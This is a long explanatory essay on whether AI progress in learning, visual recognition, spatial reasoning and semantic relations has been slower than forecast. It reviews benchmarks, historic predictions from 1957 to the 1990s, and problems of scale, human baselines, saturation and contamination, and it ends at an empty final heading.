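# Has AI progress in learning, visual recognition, spatial reasoning and semantic relations been slower than expected?

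## The four abilities and how they are tested

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would be able to do tasks that usually require human intelligence, and people still dispute whether progress has been slower or faster than predicted. The answer may differ among the four abilities considered here: learning, visual recognition (identifying what is in an image), spatial reasoning (working out where things are and how they move) and understanding semantic relations (links between meanings, such as a robin being a kind of bird).

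People use AI's record against past forecasts to decide how seriously to take new predictions of rapid progress. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares two such forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, had put artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches people at nearly all mental work) about a decade away and complained of "over-predictions in the industry". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026. Khoja and Hiscott thought a decade was too long, based on how fast scores were rising on the abilities where the best systems still trailed people.

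Governments also have to guess how fast AI will improve, and they have more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, concluded that general-purpose AI was improving faster than many experts had anticipated. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may write useless rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Waiting seems less risky to a government that believes AI usually arrives late.

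### Learning, and the terms that come with it

Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* still uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning. A program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a spam filter, E is a set of emails that people have marked spam or not spam, T is sorting new mail, and P is the share of new mail that the filter sorts correctly.

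The marked emails are the filter's training data. Its makers also need test data, emails the filter has never seen, because a program can do well on its training data by fitting quirks in that data and then fail on anything new. This is called overfitting (University of Toronto, *Lecture 5*, 2020).

Most of today's leading systems learn using a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. When the network gives a wrong answer during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine the edges into faces or objects. The network learns these features without a programmer specifying them. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts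 of text, and a multimodal model is a general-purpose model that takes images or video as well as text.

Mitchell's definition sets no limit on experience, E, and machines and people differ most visibly in how much of it they need. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus reports an estimate that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. By contrast, a new office assistant learns a routine task from a handful of demonstrations. So a researcher can correctly say that a machine has learned Go, even though a critic would also be right that it learned extremely slowly.

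François Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test learning in the critic's sense. ARC is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In a typical task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair is the first after an unstated change, such as filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver must then apply the same change to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) defines the demonstrations as the experience and the rule as the skill, so all the learning happens within one puzzle. Continual learning is different because it means learning new things after the main training has ended without losing old ones. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott gave OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for continual learning, reasoning that such models are "frozen" once training stops. Yet they judged that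 GPT-5 was approaching human fluency on logical puzzles, where GPT-4 had struggled even with simple ones, so anyone judging progress in learning has to specify which kind they mean.

### Recognising, placing and relating things

Visual recognition has the simplest test of the four abilities. A system receives a photograph and must pick a label, such as "teapot", from a fixed list. The answer is correct if it matches the recorded label. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known source of these tests. Harder versions require a system to draw a box around each object, trace its outline, or mark the joints of a moving body. Performance depends on the conditions as much as on the task. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI on five-level scales, where level 5 means full human equivalence. It put the best vision systems of November 2024 at level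 3 because they could handle modest changes in lighting and in the target's appearance, but not large ones.

Spatial reasoning covers positions, shapes, viewpoints and movements, including ones the solver is not shown directly. In a text item, the solver might read that the lamp is left of the book and the book is left of the cup, and have to combine these two relations to work out where the cup is relative to the lamp. *More Than Seeing* (2026) draws on several benchmarks of this type. StepGame consists of directional statements, SpaRTUN adds distance, containment and contact, and FoREST varies the frame of reference, since "left of the chair" can mean the viewer's left or the chair's own. Other items use pictures or video. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave video-generating models an item in which a ball rolls down across angled obstacles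 and the model has to show which of three containers it lands in.

For semantic relations, the usual raw material is a dictionary or something like one. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) took word pairs from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets to each other. Four of the links have names that recur in this field:

- a hypernym is a more general term ("animal" for "dog");
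- a hyponym is a more specific one ("dog" for "animal");
- synonyms have similar meanings;
- antonyms have opposite meanings.

The researchers drew 1,000 pairs for each relation and another 1,000 with no relation, such as "dog" and "table". Each test item is a pair of words, and the solver names the relation or answers that there is none. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) uses definitions instead. Given one dictionary entry that describes a wheel and another that describes a car, a system should work out that the first thing is part of the second. Having seen "wheel" near "car" many times helps a system less here than it does with word pairs.

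The four abilities are easier to separate in theory than in use. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch the cup behind the box. The robot must recognise a cup and a box, which is hard if the box hides most of the cup. It must also work out where "behind" is, and from whose viewpoint. If there is only a mug there, it must treat the mug as an acceptable substitute. If the robot comes back with nothing, its owner cannot tell from that alone which ability failed.

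Test results are ambiguous in the same way. Khoja and Hiscott cite Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. Top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the problems instead of pictures. When an engineer enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, the models' performance dropped sharply. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the weak point was probably perception, not reasoning. That is plausible, but whoever writes a text description of a puzzle has already done part of the solving by deciding which features matter.

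Organizations also divide these abilities differently. The OECD has separate scales for vision and for "knowledge, learning and memory", but it mentions spatial relationships under problem solving and puts much of semantics under language. A "vision" score from one source may therefore include tasks classed as spatial reasoning in another.

### Comparing machines with people

A benchmark score means little alone, so it helps to compare it with what random guessing would score and what people score. On the dictionary-definition test, only eight of the seventeen language models in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* beat random answers overall. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark from Apple, people averaged 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott report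 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 70.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Those figures are old by now, but they show how the comparison works.

"A stated group" is the part that readers tend to skip. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a successor to ARC in which the solver plays small games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the solver needs:

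$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions by the baseline human}}{\text{actions by the system}}\right)^2$$

If the baseline human finishes in 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. A system that takes fewer actions than the human can score up to 115% on a level. The baseline is a mid-ranking player among the people who tried the level. If the designers had chosen the fastest player instead, every system would score lower for the same performance.

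A model's score can also depend on the software around it. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Its overall score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. A forecast of 90% by the end of 2026 would be correct only on the second score.

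### Three ways of building a system

In the oldest approach, programmers write facts and rules in a formal language, and the machine combines them. Forbus gives the example of a program that is told that dogs are often affectionate and that people often keep pets for affection, and can conclude that some people keep dogs as pets. These stores of facts can be very large. In 2019 Google's Knowledge Graph, which records things and the relationships among them, had 70 billion facts about more than a billion entities. Systems that reason by explicit rules can also follow much longer chains than a person could, and engineers use them to find software bugs that appear only after thirty or more events in sequence. But such stores contain almost nothing about what a sleeping cat looks like. Hand-written knowledge suited semantic relations, which are easy to state, much better than vision, because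 people recognise a cat at once but struggle to explain how.

The second approach replaces the rules with a neural network that learns one task from examples. For years, computer vision and language processing both worked this way. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) notes that language researchers used separate models for translation, question answering and summarization. In vision, Segment Anything traces the outlines of objects, and the YOLO family of models finds objects and draws boxes around them. Such systems can be excellent at one task and useless at a closely related one. Some systems combined the two approaches, such as AlphaGo, which joined a trained network to a hand-written search routine.

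The third approach, general models, trains a model on very large and varied data before applying it to particular tasks. Hochlehnert and colleagues trace this change in language processing through three OpenAI models. GPT-1 needed further training for each task. GPT-2 began to do some tasks from an instruction alone, known as zero-shot. GPT-3 could follow the pattern of a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

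Vision has followed the same path some years later. Hochlehnert and colleagues at Google DeepMind invented a colour change that a model was unlikely to know already, which swaps, inverts and shifts the red, green and blue in a picture. When Google's video model Gemini Omni 1.1 had only a written description of the rule, it did about as badly as if it had left the picture unchanged. One visual example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 input layouts they tried with still images. They also say that such models do not yet rival those built for a single vision task. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Robert Geirhos, who also co-wrote the Hochlehnert paper, argues that general video models will nonetheless unite a field in which each task has had its own model.

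This history makes old predictions harder to score. A forecaster who expected better rules to enable machines to see may have been roughly right about the date but wrong about the method. And since a general model can improve at several abilities at once, a long period of little progress under one approach is weak evidence about the pace under the next.

### Expected by whom, and when

Whether progress has been "slower than expected" depends on whose forecast it is compared with and when that forecast was made. If AGI arrived in 2031, for example, it would be about four years earlier than Karpathy estimated but several years after the date Amodei thought possible.

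Even that comparison assumes that both men mean the same thing by AGI, and Khoja and Hiscott point out that people in the field disagree on what it is. They therefore fixed a definition that gives ten abilities equal weight and uses a "well-educated human adult" as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja then gave a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The choice of abilities is debatable, but this is a checkable forecast, meaning that it has a known author, date, task, threshold and deadline and so can turn out right or wrong. The prediction "about a decade away" has an author and a date but no threshold.

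A forecast that can now be checked shows how much the choice of forecaster matters. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher, in a range they had given very little probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's experiment, which ran until 2023, his own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the most accurate, while those of the "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on other questions) at the firm Hypermind were the least accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, says that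 experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different experts, so it is worth checking the original forecast before repeating either one.

The date of a forecast matters as well as its author. By the second year of the experiment, machine-learning researchers had adjusted their predictions to fit the results better, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. A score that would have astonished a researcher in 2021 could be roughly what they expected a year or two later.

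## Finding out what was expected: promises and plans from 1957 to 1993

Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on a named benchmark, so anyone can check them. Older forecasts are usually harder to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters were often too vague and rarely said how confident they were. Early AI predictions have the further problem that most people know them only as single sentences that later writers quoted, sometimes wrongly.

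Recovering a forecast from this period takes four steps:

1. Find the original text and read what surrounds the famous sentence.
2. Write down the author, date, task, threshold and deadline, and leave a gap where the author left one.
3. Decide whether the author was predicting, planning or asking for money. Planners may set targets that they expect to miss, and applicants for funds have a reason to promise a lot.
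4. Ask whether the author spoke for the field.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous predictions. Simon delivered them at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, and the speech appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years:

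- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

The chess prediction can be checked directly, and it failed in November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match until 1997, so the task took forty years instead of ten. Whether the predictions about mathematics and music came true depends on who decides what is "important" or has "aesthetic value". Simon mentioned that a competent judge already found the music of ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois,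 aesthetically interesting, so a lenient scorer could have counted the music prediction as met almost at once.

None of the four concerns vision, space or the meanings of words. Simon did describe a program that had learned to tell the letters O and A apart by sight, but he offered it as evidence of what computers could already do.

Simon also said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist treats this as part of the ten-year forecast, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that Simon gave it no date. The speech supports Muehlhauser, since Simon put "within ten years" in each of the four numbered predictions but not in this one.

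Simon also forecast in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and the context does less to soften this forecast. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when machines are better at every job, as long as the machines' lead is smallest there. So Simon still predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and that was wrong. Simon made a much better forecast in the same passage, that people would keep jobs longest in face-to-face services and in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

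### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July, Papert (1966) planned to use the summer workers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". He divided the job among eleven named people so that they could work independently. People often retell the project as a plan to solve computer vision in one summer, but its goal was smaller.

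The system would start from a picture taken by a vidisector, an electronic camera that measured brightness point by point. One program would find connected regions whose surface was uniform, for example in colour. Other programs would trace each region's outline and describe its shape. A cylinder seen at an angle, for example, shows one smooth convex face and another with four edges, two of them straight and parallel. A final program would compare such descriptions with stored ones and name the object.

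Papert called these stages figure-ground analysis (separating objects from the background), region description and object identification. He also set targets of increasing difficulty for July and August. He gave no threshold for success on any of them, so the table uses nine correct answers out of ten, on scenes the programmers had not used while building the system.

| Papert's goal | Checkable version | When machines first met it |
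|---|---|---|
| Figure-ground analysis | By 31 July 1966, a program separates balls, bricks and cylinders from a plain background in 9 of 10 new scenes | Probably by 1972 |
| Region description | By the same date, it correctly describes the shape and surface of 9 of 10 regions in those scenes | Probably by 1972 |
| Object identification | By the same date, it names 9 of 10 of those objects, none of which overlap | Probably by 1972 |
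| First extension for August | By 31 August 1966, it does the same for objects with complex surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it | After 1972, and by the 2010s |
| Second extension for August | By the same date, it also names 9 of 10 tools, cups and similar objects | Perhaps by 1972 on plain backgrounds; by the 2010s on ordinary ones |

The 1972 dates are based on two sources. In the *Lighthill Report*, a review of AI that he finished in July 1972, James Lighthill (1973) complained about how much computer time it took to distinguish everyday objects of markedly different shapes against a fairly clean background, so programs could do it, but slowly. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973) wrote that his department at Edinburgh had programs that identified a limited set of objects by their appearance. Neither gave an error rate, so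 the table says "probably".

It is harder to say when the August goals were met. Lighthill's remark about clean backgrounds suggests that cluttered ones were still too difficult in 1972. The neural networks of the 2010s could name cups and tools in ordinary scenes, so the goals had been met by then at the latest. The cigarette pack was much harder than the brick because a program that looks for regions of constant colour breaks a printed surface into dozens of pieces, and then has to work out that they belong to one object.

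The summer's results were more modest than either month's target. *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) documented some of the programs that October. Leslie Lamport later wrote that the document was "of no technical interest".

As a forecast, the memo was off by up to six years for its July target and perhaps by decades for its August targets. But Papert was organising students' work, and he never said how likely he thought success was. A laboratory head can reasonably set a target that has a one-in-five chance of being met if partial results would be useful. The memo is better evidence that he misjudged which steps would be hard, because he allowed a few weeks for going from plain bricks to printed packets and then to cups.

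### What Minsky wrote, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky, who worked with Papert at MIT, made several forecasts, some easier to check than others. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Minsky gave no deadline, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

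In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading, even for the machines of 1997, although "few" and "substantially" are vague.

The evidence for the most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is much weaker. Brad Darrach's *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team had been changing computers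 during Darrach's visit and never gave him a demonstration. Yet Darrach describes watching the robot search four rooms, push a ramp into place and roll up it. He also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky may still have said something like this, and his denial doesn't settle the question, because he had a reason to deny it. But Darrach's account of the robot was too unreliable for the quotation to be counted as Minsky's forecast. The same caution applies to Darrach's report that other researchers said "give us 15 years", and to his own claim that a few added equations would let Shakey recognise a familiar face every time. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971*, submitted to the military's research agency, listed more restrained immediate goals, including handling objects under visual control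 and understanding written stories. The proposal was a request for money, so a little exaggeration would have been normal.

### The plans of the 1980s

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The deadline is clear, but "intelligent" is too vague to test, so anyone who calls the project a failed forecast has to say which of its technical targets it missed. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, American companies responded to the announcement by forming a research consortium, and Britain responded by restoring AI funding it had cut.

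In 1983, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set milestones for machine vision and self-navigating vehicles in its Strategic Computing plan. Dated milestones are easier to check than promises of intelligence. But these were part of a funding plan, so a missed milestone may mean that the money went elsewhere rather than that progress was slow.

People sometimes cite the 1980s as a second time that researchers promised human-level machines. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of them, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, he found only three individual ones from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated from computing power. There were exceptions, such as Douglas Lenat's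 forecasts for Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Several senior researchers warned against the boom while it was happening. At a 1984 panel, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared, and that year *Fortune* reported Minsky's view that expert systems mostly used techniques twenty years old.

### How general was the early optimism?

The forecasts above are famous largely because they failed. If a researcher in 1960 correctly expected little progress by 1970, later writers had no reason to quote the prediction, and the researcher may never have published it. This selection bias makes the famous forecasts unrepresentative. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers do not mention how fast progress towards human-level AI would be. Only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists.

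The best remedy is to ask a whole group the same question. In 1972 someone asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Michie published the results the next year, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). AI Impacts also says that almost all the respondents expected it to take over 20 years, which fits those figures only if most of the 27% chose exactly 20.

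That is far from three to eight years. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet turned out wrong. But the fifty-year limit passed in 2022, and no system had adult human-level intelligence by then, in any usual sense of the phrase. So about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic. Their typical answer was too early, but by far less than Simon's.

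A more serious limitation of the poll than its vague wording is that by 1972 researchers had already lived through fifteen years of disappointments, so their answers cannot show what the field believed when Simon spoke or when Papert wrote his memo. For those years we have only scattered statements, some of them cautious. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets "within the next decade or two" unless brain science had a breakthrough. Shannon also thought that good machine translation would need some notion of the text's meaning, and that this might take considerable time. Both forecasts held up well, but hardly anyone repeats them. A computer-chess specialist quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the chess prediction because he knew too much about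 chess, though he placed the speech in the wrong year, so his memory may not be exact.

However, Muehlhauser found no other pessimistic forecasts by early AI scientists in the time he had. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If so, McCarthy had changed his mind by April 1972, when he wrote to Michie from Stanford University (1972) that this might take five hundred years, "but it may be only five years". He thought researchers had probably not yet identified the fundamental problems. His range is honest, but it is so wide that it could hardly turn out wrong and would have been little use to anyone deciding what to fund.

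So more than two or three people shared the early optimism. But the poll makes it unlikely that most researchers still believed the boldest predictions by 1972. A critic who interviewed many of them that year came to a similar view.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion on AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He wrote that most of them confessed to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment", having entered the field around 1950 or 1960 with high hopes. He added that the publicized predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that those researchers were embarrassed when the predictions failed.

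Lighthill gave examples from all four abilities. Recognising printed letters had proved surprisingly difficult, and recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Programs that learned to recognise speech could handle only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Translation had cost enormous sums with little useful result. Robots' hand-eye coordination was far below human level even on simple tasks.

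Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster, so a search that works on a toy problem becomes hopeless on a real one. Ten yes-or-no choices give about a thousand combinations, and twenty give about a million. Michie showed how knowledge could help. When a program interprets a line drawing of solid objects, it has to decide what each line represents, such as an edge that sticks out or the border of a shadow. At one type of corner, about 2,500 combinations were conceivable, but only about 80 could occur in a real scene. Lighthill accepted that stored knowledge made programs work, but objected that people had to supply it afresh for each narrow area, which left a general machine "as remote as ever".

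He also made a forecast, reporting that people who had studied the work generally concluded it was unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and can handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. That was about right. His remark about handwriting gives no date, so it fails the same test as Minsky's bet.

The Council printed replies alongside Lighthill's report, which had divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and a "bridge" between them. Lighthill identified the bridge with building robots and considered it a failure. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that this middle area was basic research with its own clear aim, to find out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

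McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the same complaint and disputed some of the comparisons. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems as proof that conventional engineering did better than AI. McCarthy pointed out that those systems rely on radio signals and a runway known to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would require a machine that could see.

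These are good arguments for funding the research, but they do not show that its progress had met expectations. McCarthy conceded part of that charge. He attributed the published predictions with dates to researchers who believed they had found a general method for solving any problem, such as the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague. If he was right, the researchers most likely to publish dated forecasts were those with the most faith in their own approach, so such forecasts would be a poor sample of what the field expected.

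The report damaged AI's standing with British funders for almost a decade. McCarthy, meanwhile, had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than experienced amateurs by 1978.

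## Measuring how far a field has come

McCarthy's chess bet could be settled by the result of a match, but many people who call AI slow are making a claim about how much it has improved, for example that machine vision has advanced only a little since 1966. To judge that claim, they have to choose a scale, decide whose performance counts as human, and check that the test still measures what it measured at the start.

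### Points, errors and odds

Suppose one image-recognition system improves from 50% to 59% correct and another from 90% to 99%. Both gain nine points, but the first system's errors fall by 18%, from 50 per hundred images to 41, while the second's fall by 90%, from 10 to 1. Either improvement saves nine corrections per hundred images for someone who fixes the mistakes by hand, but the second matters much more to someone who wants to leave the system unsupervised. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a similar contrast between an autopilot, where nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, and scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could be transformative.

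Researchers who compare many systems over many years often use odds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model *m* has a single level of capability, C, that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D, and that an S-shaped curve connects them to the score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

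Here α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, it scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. With the same α, going from 50% to 59% is a gain of 0.36 units, and going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4 units, more than six times as much.

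The method lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much better. Easier benchmarks can separate the two, and the overlaps between benchmarks connect them to later models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved at a roughly constant rate of about 0.55 units a year.

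Lewis objects that the equal steps on this scale come from the S-shaped curve, which the researchers chose by convention. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. Lewis thinks benchmarks can usually show which model is better but not by how much.

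The choice of scale can change how fast progress appears. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people need for the software and research tasks that a model completes half the time. This task length has doubled about every 196 days, so its graph curves steeply upwards, while capability scores of Ho's kind rise much more steadily. Yet Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of task length well from their capability scores, so the two graphs show much the same history. Lewis points out that if task length were a true measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

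The choice of scale matters a great deal for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not for a forecast such as "90% on this benchmark by 2026", where the forecaster has already chosen the scale.

### Whose score counts as human

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and researchers should report the percentage of them that the machine beats. "Human level" could mean the median, where a machine matches half of these adults, or the 99th percentile, where it matches almost all of them.

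Many published baselines are much rougher. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which models had beaten the human score. For some tasks, the human score came from only 100 test items, with five workers voting on each answer, and some workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. If the true human score is 90%, a score from 100 items can easily be six points too high or too low, so a model that leads by two points may not be better than people.

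Setting the human baseline by majority vote makes it higher than a typical person's score. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time, so a machine that scores 88% does better than a typical person but worse than the group. Low pay may lower the baseline, since hurried workers make more mistakes.

Ordinary adults are sometimes the wrong comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, favors comparison with experts because developers often want to know whether a model has reached expert level. It requires developers to report how many people took part and their qualifications. The same information would help in measuring progress on any of the four abilities. Most adults can name a teapot but few can name a rare beetle, so machines may match "people"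 at one of these tasks years before the other.

### Saturation, contamination and moving finish lines

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer shows progress. The ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks, including ImageNet, have errors in their answer keys. A field judged by a saturated benchmark will seem to have stopped progressing, even if systems are still getting better at harder versions of the task.

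Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, separate saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models also have almost equal scores but are still far from the ceiling. A new method may end stagnation, but a saturated benchmark has little room left for anyone to improve. To detect crowding at the top, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap that chance could produce, SE:

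$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The index S is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they clearly differ. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions where the two scores compared are 95% and 93%, the researchers' formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.70, which they class as high.

That SE is large for so many questions because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, the square root, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full count, the SE would be 0.3 points and the two models would be easy to tell apart. When they tried the full count on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% kept the same category.

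They rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The index measures how close the leading models' scores are to one another, not how close they are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may only be stagnating. Reaching the human baseline does not count as saturation, because models can all beat people and still score differently from one another. Saturation was common even among benchmarks under two years old, at 43%, compared with 55% among those over five. In February, METR (2026) reported that its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated.

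Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or answers, and it usually makes progress look faster than it is. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding by the developers of the language model Llama 2 that over 16% of MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, was contaminated. For multimodal models, the training data can include test images as well as test text.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that shows how much contamination can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. The contaminated copy's score was nearly double the clean copy's on one mathematics contest and the same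 on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a high score does not prove contamination. Contamination raised the average score by more than half as much as training on eighty times as many clean examples did.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) proposes detecting memorised answers by changing the meaning of the test items given to vision-language models. A model that has memorised the original answer is likely to fail when the picture changes, whereas one that can do the task should still succeed. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the test secret, but this may not prevent saturation. The four private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, though four is too few to prove much.

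A changed definition of the task is harder to spot because the change is in people's thinking. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that researchers cannot see the full size of some problems until they have solved parts of them. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess. When programs played well by searching through moves, people decided that chess did not require general thinking. Makers of self-driving cars learned that pranksters would put traffic cones on the bonnets only after the cars were on the road. If the goal keeps getting harder, a field can improve for decades and seem no closer to reaching it.

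The essay is right that people often change the standard for success for good reasons. But an old forecast has to be judged by its original standard. A machine that names the cups and tools in Papert's memo has met his goal, even though nobody today would say it had solved vision.

New definitions can affect surveys too. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine-learning researchers typically gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2057. Earlier surveys had given median dates between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts had adopted a stricter definition of what the machines had to do, so the later date may not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

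### Hanson's question

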